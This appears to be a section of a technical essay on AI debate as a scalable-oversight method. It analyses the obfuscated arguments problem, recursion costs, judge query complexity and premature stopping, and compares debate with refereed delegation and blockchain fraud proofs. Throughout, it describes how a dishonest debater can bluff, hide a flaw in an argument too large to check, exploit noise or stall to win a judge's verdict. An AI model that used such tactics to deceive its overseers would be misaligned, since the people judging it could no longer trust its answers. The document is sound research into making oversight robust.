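| | Bob always disputes the left subclaim | Bob always disputes the right subclaim |
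|---|---|---|
| Alice always puts the false subclaim on the left | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Alice always puts the false subclaim on the right | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| The false subclaim's position depends on a fact that neither debater can compute | Bob wins half the time | Bob wins half the time |

For the two Alices with a fixed habit, the statement "for every Alice, there is a Bob who beats her" is true, because each habit has a matching reply. The stronger statement "there is a Bob who beats every Alice" is false, because each Bob in the table loses to one of these two Alices, and a Bob who tosses a coin wins only half the time against either.

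If we also allow the Alice in the bottom row, who doesn't know where her own flaw is, even the weaker statement becomes false. She has no habit for Bob to learn, so no Bob beats her. This is the strategy version of the problem, and it is why naive recursion fails under either order.

The 2025 theorem gives the weaker guarantee for Bob, that for every Alice there is a Bob who does well against her on average. For completeness, it reverses the order of the quantifiers, so a single honest Alice has to do well against every Bob, however much computation he uses. Li and colleagues give Bob a single strategy as well, which they argue makes training more stable because Bob doesn't have to keep adapting to Alice's current strategy.

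If Bob has a single efficient strategy, the judge could in principle replace Bob by running his program. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* uses this to reduce such debates to arguments by a lone prover. Bob is still useful in practice, because his predictions of the judge's answers don't count as human effort.

### Short computations with long explanations

All of these requirements count computation steps, but a person may not be able to judge the AI's own steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen published in June 2024, distinguishes t, the number of steps the AI needs to reach an answer, from T, the number of steps in an argument that a person could check. The 2023 protocols keep the honest debater's work close to T. If T is vastly larger than t, an honest AI can know the answer and still lack the computation to debate it.

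Human experts are in a similar position. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert is often justified in being 90% confident in a claim, but can much less often, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson checking every step.

Translating an AI's computation into steps a human can judge may be infeasible even if it lengthens the computation only polynomially. The post considers a polynomial bound reasonable, since human judgement is itself a computation, but notes that the polynomial might be t^100. A ten-step computation would then need 10^100 human-judgeable steps. The post gives the example of an AI that has learned a quick heuristic from its training data, where the only argument a person could check is about as long as the data itself.

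Recursion was meant to spare debaters from writing out the full argument. Suppose the AI's computation has 1,000 steps, and a person could judge each one if someone expanded it into 1,000 smaller steps. The full human-judgeable argument then has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out her 1,000 steps, Bob disputes one, and she expands only that one, so she writes 2,000 steps in total.

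To show where this fails, the post models the debaters' knowledge as a second oracle, in addition to the judgement oracle. Either oracle can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", and the debaters know everything the judge knows and possibly more. A dishonest Alice can now write down 1,000 steps to which the true response is "I don't know" and confidently answer yes or no to each. If exactly one answer is wrong, neither debater knows which, so Bob has to expand all 1,000 steps to be sure of finding it, which brings the total back to a million.

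This time Alice has lied about what she knows, which suggests a way to catch her. Bob could make up a similar problem to which he secretly has the answer and give it to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. In the factoring case, he multiplies two large primes and asks the copy about the factors of the product. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, Alice was probably bluffing about the original number. If the copy bluffs too, Bob can prove it wrong by revealing the primes.

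For this to work, Bob must be able to produce solved problems that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a case where he can't. Nobody can feasibly work back from a cryptographic hash function's output to its input. If the problem is to find an input that produces a given output, Bob can pick an input, compute the output and set that as the problem. But if every problem in the debate has the same fixed target, such as a string of zeros, he has no shortcut and can't solve them any more easily than Alice can. The word "similar" is also a difficulty, because a fresh copy that doesn't know the factors of Bob's number is evidence about Alice only if the two problems are about equally hard. In a reply under the post, its authors concede that they didn't know how to state that assumption in a useful form.

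## How recursion depth sets the cost for judge and debaters

If Bob can't tell which subclaim is false and can't expose Alice's bluff, he can still guess. His chance of guessing right depends on the number of leaves in the argument tree.

Suppose Alice claims to have carried out a computation of T steps correctly. She and Bob can keep halving it until one step is left, as in the debate about a PSPACE machine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that this also works for any argument a judge could check in T steps, which gives a tree of width 2 and depth log₂ T. For 2^20 (1,048,576) steps, the depth is 20.

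Alice could also split her claim into more parts at a time.

| Subclaims per split (q) | Levels (d) | Subclaims Alice writes in one debate (q × d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 32 | 4 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Every row has the same number of leaves, q^d = 1,048,576. If one leaf is false and Bob chooses at random, he reaches it with probability q^−d, about one in a million. A shallower tree doesn't improve his odds, but it makes Alice write more. In the bottom row she has written out every step, so Bob can check them all instead of choosing at random.

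Catching the flaw takes 1,048,576 random debates on average. About 727,000 debates give an even chance of catching it, and 3.1 million give a 95% chance. By then Alice has written more than 120 million subclaims, whereas writing out the whole argument once would have taken about a million, so recursion adds work if Bob can only guess.

These figures assume that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge instead gives the wrong verdict in 1% of debates, an honest Alice loses 1% of the time, and a dishonest one loses about one more debate per million. Telling these two rates apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 90 billion debates of each kind. Training based only on wins and losses would therefore give the honest Alice almost no advantage.

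Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may verify arguments too large for a person to follow, but that these may still have to be small compared with the computation used for training. With halving, each extra level doubles the number of debates needed, so ten times as much training allows only about three more levels. Arguments with many flaws are easier to catch, because if 1% of the leaves are false, one random debate in a hundred ends on a false leaf.

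If Bob picks the false half 90% of the time, he catches a single flaw in 12% of debates at depth 20, but he has almost no chance in the factoring debate, which has 1,024 splits. For arguments that tolerate some errors, Li and colleagues replace q with a smaller number, as explained in a later section.

Halving also assumes that each step has one correct result. Irving and colleagues warn that in a simulation with random noise, a dishonest Alice could choose the noise to suit her. If the simulation tosses a coin 20 times, for example, she could report 20 heads. The chance of that is about one in a million, but any single toss could have come up heads, so no leaf is false and Bob has no step to dispute, however much computation he has. Specifying the random numbers in the question gives each step one correct result again, but Irving and colleagues doubted that practical debaters could learn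 to play that version, especially if the simulated system is chaotic.

### How little the judge has to read

The judge checks only one leaf per debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little a judge can read and still always reach the right verdict. Its measure, debate query complexity, is the number of bits the judge must read from the question and transcript combined under the best possible protocol. The judge can choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. The transcript can be any length, since only the bits the judge reads count.

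One of their protocols settles a dispute about a Boolean circuit, which is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Alice says that the circuit outputs 0 on a certain input, and Bob says that it outputs 1. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts her list. (If her list gives the final gate a 1, he names that gate, because she has contradicted herself.)
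3. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

The judge reads a gate's number, which takes log(circuit size) bits, and three one-bit values, for a total of log(circuit size) + 3 bits. With 2^20 gates, Alice writes 1,048,576 values and the judge reads 23 bits. Doubling the circuit size doubles the number of values Alice writes and adds one bit to what the judge reads.

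The debaters can write less if the judge reads more. In another protocol from the paper, they trace a path through the circuit from its output back to its input. If Alice says that an AND gate outputs 0, she points to an input she claims is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, Bob points to an input of the OR gate that he claims is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads the whole path, which is at most one bit longer than the circuit's depth. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits instead of 23, while the debaters write about a thousand bits instead of a million.

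The three-step protocol also works on the judge's reasoning. In a debate about a PSPACE question, the judge runs a polynomial-time check on the transcript. Alice can write out every gate of a circuit that performs this check, and Bob can point to an error in it. The judge then reads only O(log n) bits for an n-bit question.

The converse is also true. A judge who reads a·log n bits, for some constant a, can reach fewer than n^a places in the question and transcript across all possible reading paths. The debaters can therefore skip any round the judge would never read, and the judge's instructions fit in a table of polynomial size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge who reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with a polynomial-length advice string that can depend on the question's length but not its content.

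The same counting shows that if the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. A judge who tosses coins and accepts a one-third chance of error can lower this minimum by at most about three bits. The paper's claim that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, is slightly optimistic, because 20 is the minimum. The upper bound depends on the size of the judge's check, and a check with n^3 gates would give 63 bits, which is still very little to read. Proving that debate needs much more would be hard, since a proof that some NP problem needs log n + 6 bits would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best comparable bound that the paper cites is about 5n.

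These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. This matters little for a circuit of a million gates, because Bob can check the gates one at a time. But it matters a great deal for PSPACE, where the honest debater first has to win the original debate, which may take an exponential search. In the factoring debate, Alice and Bob could use the three-step protocol on the final division, so the judge would read only a few dozen bits. Bob would still lose, because he can't steer the debate to the factor.

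Brown-Cohen and colleagues list bounded debaters as an open problem. Li and colleagues note that an existing protocol can cut the judge's work in a recursive debate to a single query, but the debaters' time still grows in proportion to q^d.

### Disagreement shrinks toward the leaves

Counting queries also leaves out how hard each one is to answer. In a large tree, the debaters may disagree so slightly about each leaf that the judge can't tell who is right.

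Suppose an argument has 30 steps that must all hold, and Bob gives the conclusion a 30% chance of being true. If he doubts every step equally and treats them as independent, he gives each one a 96% chance, since 0.96^30 is about 0.29. Alice says each step is practically certain. Their disagreement over each step is as large as the largest disagreement over a leaf in Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments. If Alice is right but the judge is only 97% sure of the step, the judge's estimate is closer to Bob's. This helps explain why those arguments often needed a judge who was at least 99% confident.

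With 1,000 steps, Bob's confidence in each step rises to 99.88%, and with a million steps his doubt about each is only about one in a million. His doubt about each step also shrinks as the number of steps grows if he is certain that there is exactly one flaw but has no idea where it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate in the 2025 paper that his doubt about each subclaim is 1/q after one split and 1/q² after two. At the leaves it is 1/q^d, which is also his chance of finding the flaw by guessing.

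Small disagreements are also hard to score. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome a higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, and trained them to maximise their average score. With natural logarithms, the honest debater in this example falls behind by 0.02 points in 98% of cases and gets ahead by 5.3 points in the other 2%, for an average lead of about 0.09. That lead comes entirely from the rare cases where the claim turns out to be false. In an argument with one false leaf among a million, such a case comes up about once in a million random debates, so better scoring doesn't remove the need for a very large number of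 debates to find the false leaf.

### Debates that end too soon

A limit on length can defeat an honest debater even if both debaters know everything. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, proved this for a simple model called feature debate. A world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The debaters know the whole list and take turns revealing one feature at a time. They have no reason to lie about a feature, because the judge could check it. The judge updates probabilities correctly but hears only N arguments from each side. Each debater scores better the closer its answer is to the judge's final estimate.

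If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater can reveal all of them without help, and the debate gives the right answer. If it depends on N + 1, the error can be as large as possible.

Suppose the question is whether 20 particular features all equal 1. They do, but the judge initially thinks each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With N = 10, the honest debater reveals ten of them and the opponent reveals ten irrelevant ones. The judge still doesn't know the other ten relevant features, so it gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 1,024.

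The opponent can also stall by revealing a feature that makes the honest answer look wrong unless another, equally unlikely feature cancels it. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the second feature. Kovařík and Carey show that the opponent can make a single distraction require several turns to answer.

A recursive debate would settle the 20-feature question much faster. Alice claims that all 20 equal 1, Bob names one that he says is 0, and the judge looks at it. Kovařík and Carey suggest adding high-level claims like Alice's to their model, partly because they would save time. But Bob can only use this shortcut if he knows which feature is 0. Debaters in the model always know, whereas a Bob with limited computation may have to search. Recursion therefore removes the length limit but brings back the obfuscated arguments problem.

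Some debates can safely end early. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their strengths, measured in log odds, add up, and each debater does best by using its strongest arguments first. Suppose Bob needs to shift the total by 5 to change who wins, his last argument was worth 0.4, and he has ten left. He can gain at most 4, so the judge can stop. Ending early also does little harm if later features matter much less than earlier ones. In a version where each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before, 100 rounds reduce the error to about a thousandth of the bound on how much the answer can vary.

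Developers could look for signs that a debate ended too soon. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge's opinion after each statement, since a debate isn't working if the judge is still changing sides at the end. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak. In their model, if the swap changes the judge's final estimate, the error can be at least half as large as the change. But a debate can pass both tests and still fail. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's estimate then stays at 50% until every relevant feature is known, so neither another argument nor a different speaking order changes it before that point.

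Irving and colleagues would also let a debater argue that a question is too deep to settle. In a debate about who wins a long game, Alice could claim that 100 moves aren't enough to decide it, and then play to delay the end while Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled. This works for perfect players, but a bounded Bob might miss a quick win and run out of moves, and the judge would then wrongly accept that the question was too deep.

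## Refereed delegation: a setting where the wrong step can always be found

Cryptographers have studied a close relative of debate in which the honest side never has to guess where the flaw is. A client with a weak computer wants the result of a long computation, so it asks several servers to carry it out. If they all return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, the client questions them until it knows whose result is right. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed how the client can always get the correct result if at least one server is honest. The longer journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), calls such protocols "refereed delegation".

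Refereed delegation needs only one honest server, and the client doesn't have to know which one it is. A majority vote among five servers fails if three of them collude, but refereed delegation works even if four do. In *VerSum*, van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014) defend the assumption that at least one server is honest by arguing that a client would only pick operators it considers honest, though someone might break into one of their servers or coerce its operator. If every server is dishonest, the client may accept a wrong result. Debate can't simply assume an honest participant, because training has to produce one.

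### Bisection

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a server, and Bob is honest. The client gives both the same program and input. At any moment, the state of the machine running the program is the contents of its memory and registers, and each step changes that state according to fixed rules.

Alice and Bob start from the same state and end in different ones. Somewhere in between there must be two consecutive states such that they agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one. The client finds such a pair by bisection:

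1. The client asks both servers for the state halfway through the disputed stretch.
2. If the two replies match, the second half becomes the disputed stretch. If they differ, the first half does.
3. The client repeats this until the disputed stretch is a single step.
4. The client carries out that step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong.

Here is a run of 16 steps in which Alice goes wrong at step 11.

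| Round | State the client asks for | Replies | Disputed stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After step 8 | Same | Steps 9 to 16 |
| 2 | After step 12 | Different | Steps 9 to 12 |
| 3 | After step 10 | Same | Steps 11 and 12 |
| 4 | After step 11 | Different | Step 11 |

The client takes the state after step 10, carries out step 11, and gets Bob's answer.

Bob always wins because, at the beginning and after every round, the servers agree on the state just before the disputed stretch and disagree on the state at its end. All of Bob's states are correct, so any state that Alice agrees with him about is also correct. A correct state has only one correct successor, and Bob has it, so when the client carries out the last step, its result must match Bob's.

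Alice can lie about the intermediate states however she likes. She might return to the correct states after her first false step and leave them again later. The client may then find a later false step instead of the first, but any false step is enough to reject her.

If five servers return five different results, the client settles a dispute between two of them, drops the loser, and repeats this with the winner and the next server until one remains, which takes four disputes.

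### Hash trees

A machine with about a million 8-byte words of memory has a state of about 8 megabytes, and many machines have far larger states. Sending whole states would be slow, so the servers send hashes of them. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes, and it is infeasible to find two inputs with the same output. If two servers send the same hash, the client can treat their states as the same.

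With a single hash of the whole memory, the client would need the whole memory to check the last step. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this. As *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes, the server hashes each word separately, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For a memory of eight words, there are eight hashes at the bottom, then four, then two, then the root.

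Suppose Bob has sent the root and wants to prove that word 3 is 57. He sends the word and three hashes: the hash of word 4, the hash covering words 1 and 2, and the hash covering words 5 to 8. The client hashes 57, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and checks that it gets the root. To convince the client of a different value for word 3, a server would have to find two inputs with the same hash. If the step changes word 3, the client can combine the hash of the new value with the same three hashes to get the root of the next state. The client can therefore check a step after seeing only the few words that the step reads or writes.

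A server could still give inconsistent answers during the dispute. *Dave* (2024) describes a remedy that Nehab and Teixeira introduced in 2022. Each server builds a second tree, whose leaves are the root hashes of its successive states, and sends the root of this tree along with its result. Every reply during the bisection must then include a proof that it belongs to the tree. This matters when several parties can defend the same result, because otherwise a saboteur could submit the correct result and then lose the dispute on purpose.

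The correctness argument needs a limit on Alice's computing power only because the protocol uses hashes. *Refereed delegation of computation* also gives a one-round protocol that works against servers with any amount of computing power, with a small chance of error, but only for computations that split well into parallel parts.

### A run of 2^40 steps

Now suppose the program takes 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion. The memory has 2^20 words of 8 bytes, and each step touches four words.

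| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rounds of bisection | 40 |
| Hashes the two servers send during bisection | 80, or 2,560 bytes |
| Data needed to check the last step | 4 words and 80 hashes, or 2,592 bytes |
| Client's work on the last step | 1 step and about 105 hash calculations |
| Extra running for each server | Less than one more run |

At a billion steps per second, the whole run takes about 18 minutes, and the client repeats one step, which takes a billionth of a second. A year-long run at the same speed would need only 55 rounds.

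The last row of the table is for servers that kept no intermediate states and have to recompute them. Bob saves the state at the start of the disputed stretch and runs the program from there to the midpoint. That takes half the original run in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on, which adds up to less than one full run. He also hashes 40 states, which takes about 84 million hash calculations. In total, he therefore does about twice the work of the computation, and if nobody disputes the result he only has to run it once.

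Saving some intermediate states reduces the computation needed to resolve a dispute. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protocol to neural network training, where the state includes all of the model's parameters. Hashing the state of an 8-billion-parameter model took about 15 seconds, so doing it after every training step would add a lot of time. Instead, the servers save 20 states during training. If there is a dispute, they rerun only the disputed twentieth and save 20 states within it, and so on down to one training step. This adds less than 6% overhead to training. A second search within that step finds a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, for the client to check.

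### Why the honest server never has to search

The halving game works much less well with one server. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions* (Rothblum, 2026) describes a version in which a single prover states the midpoint and the client picks a half at random. A lying prover can put its false step in either half, and once the client picks the half without it, the prover can answer everything truthfully. The client catches the lie with probability 1/T for a run of T steps. For 2^40 steps this is about one in 1.1 trillion, the same chance as Bob has when guessing his way down a tree of width 2 and depth 40.

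With a second server, the client can compare two hashes to determine which half to choose, instead of guessing. This raises the chance of catching a lie from one in 1.1 trillion to certainty, provided nobody can break the hash function.

Bob's server can supply the correct hash every time because it has run the program and has, or can recompute, every correct state. He knows that Alice's result is wrong because he did the computation himself, so he can use the same computation to locate her error. In the factoring debate, he knew she was wrong from a primality test, which shared no steps with her argument, so he had nothing to compare with her subclaims.

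This advantage exists only if the client fixes the program and the input in advance, each step has exactly one correct result, and Bob has the computing resources to run the whole program. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, note that the existing protocols are meant for "fully specified deterministic computations" whose inputs the client can read in full.

### If Bob can't afford the run

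Suppose the client asks the servers to run a program that divides N by every number from 2 up to the square root of N and records whether it has found a factor. The program is fixed and every step has one correct result. For N = 221 it needs 13 divisions, so Bob runs it and wins any dispute.

For RSA-2048, the program is far too long for either server to run. Alice says the final record reads "none found". Bob knows from the primality test that it should read "found". The client asks for the record at the halfway point, and Alice says "none found" again. Bob has to guess whether the program would have reached the factor by then.

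Suppose the search would have found a factor in the first half, but Bob also says "none found". He and Alice now agree on a false state, and the dispute moves to the second half, where there is no factor. From then on, Alice's claim that the record doesn't change is true. After about a thousand more rounds, Bob is left claiming that a particular number divides N. The client checks by division, finds that it doesn't, and rejects Bob, the honest server.

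So removing this condition alone brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice hasn't run the program either, but she can say "none found" at every point without doing any work.

Rerunning only part of the computation doesn't help Bob much. If he reruns a random 1%, he has a 1% chance of catching a single false step. Proof-of-Learning is meant to improve on random checking when the computation is neural network training. The verifier reruns the stretches in which the model's parameters changed most, on the theory that honest training usually makes small changes. Arun and colleagues report that many practical attacks on such methods have been demonstrated. This isn't surprising, because a dishonest trainer who knows which stretches the verifier will rerun can try to cheat in the others.

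### If Alice chooses the decomposition

Letting Alice choose where to cut the run does little harm, because Bob has the correct state at every point and can respond to any cut. She could drag out the dispute by cutting off one step at a time, but a rule against very uneven cuts would prevent this.

Letting Alice choose the program is much more dangerous. Suppose the question is again whether RSA-2048 is prime. Bob wins if the client chooses the Miller-Rabin test, because his server can run it, but he loses if Alice can insist on trial division, which his server can't finish.

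In a debate, Alice does have this power, because she writes the argument. The obfuscated arguments problem arises again if she can find a decomposition whose subclaims Bob can't feasibly evaluate. If he can evaluate all of them, he can compare his answers with hers and find the flaw, as he would in refereed delegation.

### If steps have more than one possible result

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can get different results when they train the same model. The client would then treat the difference as a dispute, and might reject an honest server.

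Arun and colleagues solve this with a software library that forces every chip to use the same order. The library added 67% to the time needed to train a model with about a billion parameters on one type of chip, and 312% for a much smaller model, where there is less work to do in parallel. It only works on a single chip so far. They estimate that a cryptographic proof, which would need only one server, would take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. Dealing with rounding is therefore slow, but rounding doesn't bring back the obfuscated arguments problem, because Bob can still run the program.

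Random numbers are similar if the client fixes them in advance. If Alice can choose them, Bob can lose even though no step is false, as in the noisy simulation. This is a different problem from being unable to find a false step.

Complexity theorists use "nondeterministic" for another kind of step, one in which the machine guesses. Suppose the program's only step is to guess a number between 2 and the square root of N and answer "yes" if it divides N. By convention, the correct result is "yes" if any guess would succeed. Alice says "no". Bob knows that some guess would succeed, but he can't name one, and the client can't settle the dispute by carrying out the step. This brings back the obfuscated arguments problem for the same reason as before. To replace the guess with ordinary steps, Bob would have to try every number, which is the run he couldn't carry out.

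### A proof that the cost is sometimes unavoidable

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman show that for some tasks, no protocol lets Bob win without doing this much work, unless a famous problem believed to be hard is easy.

In their setting, a client wants to know which of two models is more accurate. The models might predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction might take an expensive laboratory experiment. Two provers help the client, and one of them is honest. The client can then check one value itself and choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better model's, for a small ε.

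Their main tool is nearly the same as the prime-counting debate, except that the provers argue about the sum of a function over all 2^d inputs. After d rounds, the client checks the function at a single input. The client does little work, but the honest prover must know the correct sums, which generally requires evaluating the function at all 2^d inputs.

The proof that this requirement is unavoidable uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a certain kind of formula true. The proof constructs two versions of such a formula, one that also requires the first variable to be 1 and one that also requires it to be 0. These versions serve as the two models. A coin toss decides which one counts as the truth, and the protocol has to determine which model is more accurate.

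If some assignment makes the original formula true, the two versions differ somewhere, and the protocol must pick the right one at least two-thirds of the time. If no assignment does, both versions are false everywhere, so the protocol cannot distinguish them and is right half the time. Repeating the experiment with new coin tosses shows which case holds. Anyone who could run the provers and the client efficiently could therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. This holds even if everyone can read the models' code.

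More exactly, the provers or the client must work for roughly as long as the fastest algorithm for 3-SAT. No polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT is known, so no efficient provers are known for this task. If the provers can't read the code and can only run the models on inputs, they must try a number of inputs proportional to 2^d. This bound doesn't depend on any assumption about 3-SAT.

Comparing the models takes much less computation if the client accepts a small absolute error. Testing them on about 10,000 random inputs is enough to estimate the difference in their error rates to within about one percentage point. The provers can do the testing, and if they disagree about any values, the client checks one disputed value and believes the prover who got it right. The comparison takes a lot of computation when a few of the 2^d inputs decide the answer and the honest prover has to find them.

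### Feige and Kilian's competing provers

The idea of a weak referee who questions two powerful provers with opposite aims goes back to 1988 work by Feige and others. Feige and Kilian published the central theorem in 1997. In their setting, called a refereed game, one prover argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and both have unlimited computing power. The referee runs in polynomial time, can toss coins, and exchanges a polynomial number of messages with the provers.

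Feige and Kilian proved that refereed games can settle every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. Refereed games can't settle any problem outside EXP, so the problems they can settle are exactly those in EXP, as *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* recounts.

Ordinary debate can decide only problems in PSPACE. The difference arises because the referee in Feige and Kilian's setting can hide its questions to one prover from the other. According to the *Class Description* of refereed games in an online catalogue of complexity classes, these games also decide only problems in PSPACE if the referee's coin tosses are public.

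A computation that takes exponential time can also use exponential memory, so its states may be too long for the referee to read. Feige and Kilian dealt with this by arithmetisation, which rewrites a computation in terms of polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a referee can detect a difference by comparing them at a random point. In refereed delegation, hash trees also let a weak referee compare two huge states. They only work against servers with limited computing power, but they let the honest server do little more than run the program.

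Hash trees and bisection also have an advantage over arithmetisation when some steps ask a human judge a question. Bisection only compares the states before and after a step, whereas arithmetisation depends on the step's inner workings. The equality with EXP, like IP = PSPACE, is a result about computations without a black box such as the judge. With bisection, if Alice and Bob disagree about a step that asks the judge a question, the client can put that one question to the judge. Bob still has to know what the judge would say at every other such step, and the judge has to answer the same question the same way each time. Doubly-efficient debate, covered in a later section, starts from computations of this kind.

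## Fraud proofs on blockchains: the bisection game in use

In practice, refereed delegation is mainly used on blockchains, where the blockchain itself is the weak client. Ethereum is a public ledger that can also run programs, known as smart contracts. Many computers repeat every step of these programs, which makes the results hard to tamper with but each step expensive. Users pay a fee called gas for each step, in Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH).

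An optimistic rollup moves most of this work off Ethereum. A separate network carries out the transactions and posts a compressed copy of them to Ethereum, along with a claim about the resulting balances. Ethereum doesn't check the claim, which stands unless somebody proves it wrong within a challenge period of about a week. The alternative, a ZK rollup, posts a cryptographic proof with every result, but producing these proofs takes far more computation. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) reports that rollups of all kinds held over $55 billion in assets and handled more than 250 transactions per second, compared with about 15 on Ethereum itself.

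The idea goes back to Truebit, which Teutsch and Reitwießner proposed in 2017. Participants put down deposits, and anyone who gives a wrong answer or makes a false challenge pays a large penalty. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the paper on Truebit, predicts that people will need the bisection game "only rarely, if at all". In *Arbitrum* (2018), by Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues, the parties agree among themselves on what a program did, so the blockchain normally only has to check their signatures. Arbitrum later became a rollup. In February 2025 its developer, Offchain Labs, replaced the original dispute rules with a protocol called BoLD (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'*, 2025).

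### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose Alice tries to steal from Arbitrum One, the main Arbitrum rollup. The amounts below come from Arbitrum's documentation on the economics of disputes.

1. Alice posts a claim, called an assertion, that credits her with money she doesn't own. She has to lock up a bond of 3,600 ETH, about $9 million at the exchange rate the documentation uses.
2. Bob runs the same transactions and gets a different result. He has 45,818 Ethereum blocks, or about 6.4 days, to post the correct assertion with his own 3,600 ETH bond (Arbitrum's *Chain parameters* gives the exact window). If he doesn't have that much, he can pool funds with strangers.
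3. They bisect the rollup's history until they disagree about a single block. To continue inside the block, Bob locks up 555 ETH and they bisect over long stretches of machine steps. He then locks up another 79 ETH and they bisect down to one step.
4. Bob submits a proof of that step, and Ethereum checks it. Alice has no valid reply, so Bob's assertion builds up enough unchallenged time to win.

Bob gets back all 4,234 ETH, and Alice loses her bonds. The Arbitrum Foundation has promised to refund Bob's gas. He pays for his own computation, but Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* estimates that the heaviest stage costs about $2.50. Most of Alice's money goes to a treasury that Arbitrum's token holders control, and 1% goes to the people who put up the 555 and 79 ETH bonds against her. Giving the winner everything would weaken the deterrent, because Alice could secretly place the honest bond too and win her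 own money back.

Optimism, another large rollup project, also bisects over blocks first and then over machine instructions (*Fault Dispute Game*), but its players post a bond with every move. Under the formula in Optimism's *Bond Incentives*, the bond starts at 0.08 ETH and rises by about 9.5% per level, reaching 60 ETH at level 73. If a dispute goes all the way down, the two sides together post about 690 ETH. Optimism's *Incentivizing honesty and participation in the OP Stack's fault proof system* explains that the bonds rise gradually because an attacker could otherwise make cheap false claims just above the expensive last level.

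The players also have chess clocks. A player who is almost out of time gets an extension, which Optimism doubles at the point where an honest player has to generate the list of machine instructions. A party called the Guardian provides a human override and can change which version of the game counts for withdrawals. Optimism's deployment tool starts new chains on a version restricted to approved players.

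The public documents offer little evidence of how well these games withstand a determined attacker. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays a real dispute move by move, but the dispute took place on Sepolia, a test network. Arbitrum's account of its bonds discusses attacks on the main network only as possibilities. The designers' published cost ratios therefore come from proofs and calculations.

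### Delay attacks

The two-server theorem guarantees that Bob beats Alice, but it doesn't bound how long he must wait if other players help Alice. On a blockchain, she can supply those players herself by opening as many accounts as she can afford, and nobody can tell that they all belong to her.

Under Arbitrum's original rules, each party could play only one match at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how to exploit this with N accounts. One account posts a false assertion. The other N − 1 back the correct one, challenge the first account, and lose to it on purpose as slowly as they can. Each player's clock lasts one challenge period, so a match can take two periods and the attack takes about 2N. With ten accounts and a one-week period, that is about 20 weeks, during which honest users can't withdraw their money. Because of this attack, Arbitrum allowed only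 a short list of approved parties to take part.

BoLD prevents the deliberate losses by using a hash tree of the computation's whole history, like the one in Cartesi's protocol. It also lets Bob answer every false assertion at the same time. The dispute therefore ends within two challenge periods, no matter how many accounts Alice has, but Bob's costs grow with the number of false assertions.

Cartesi, a third rollup project, chose the opposite trade-off. Its 2022 protocol pairs assertions in a knockout tournament in which Bob has one match per round, so he needs four rounds if there are eight false assertions. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that this would take up to five weeks, compared with two for BoLD, and that a version with two levels of bisection could take 16 weeks.

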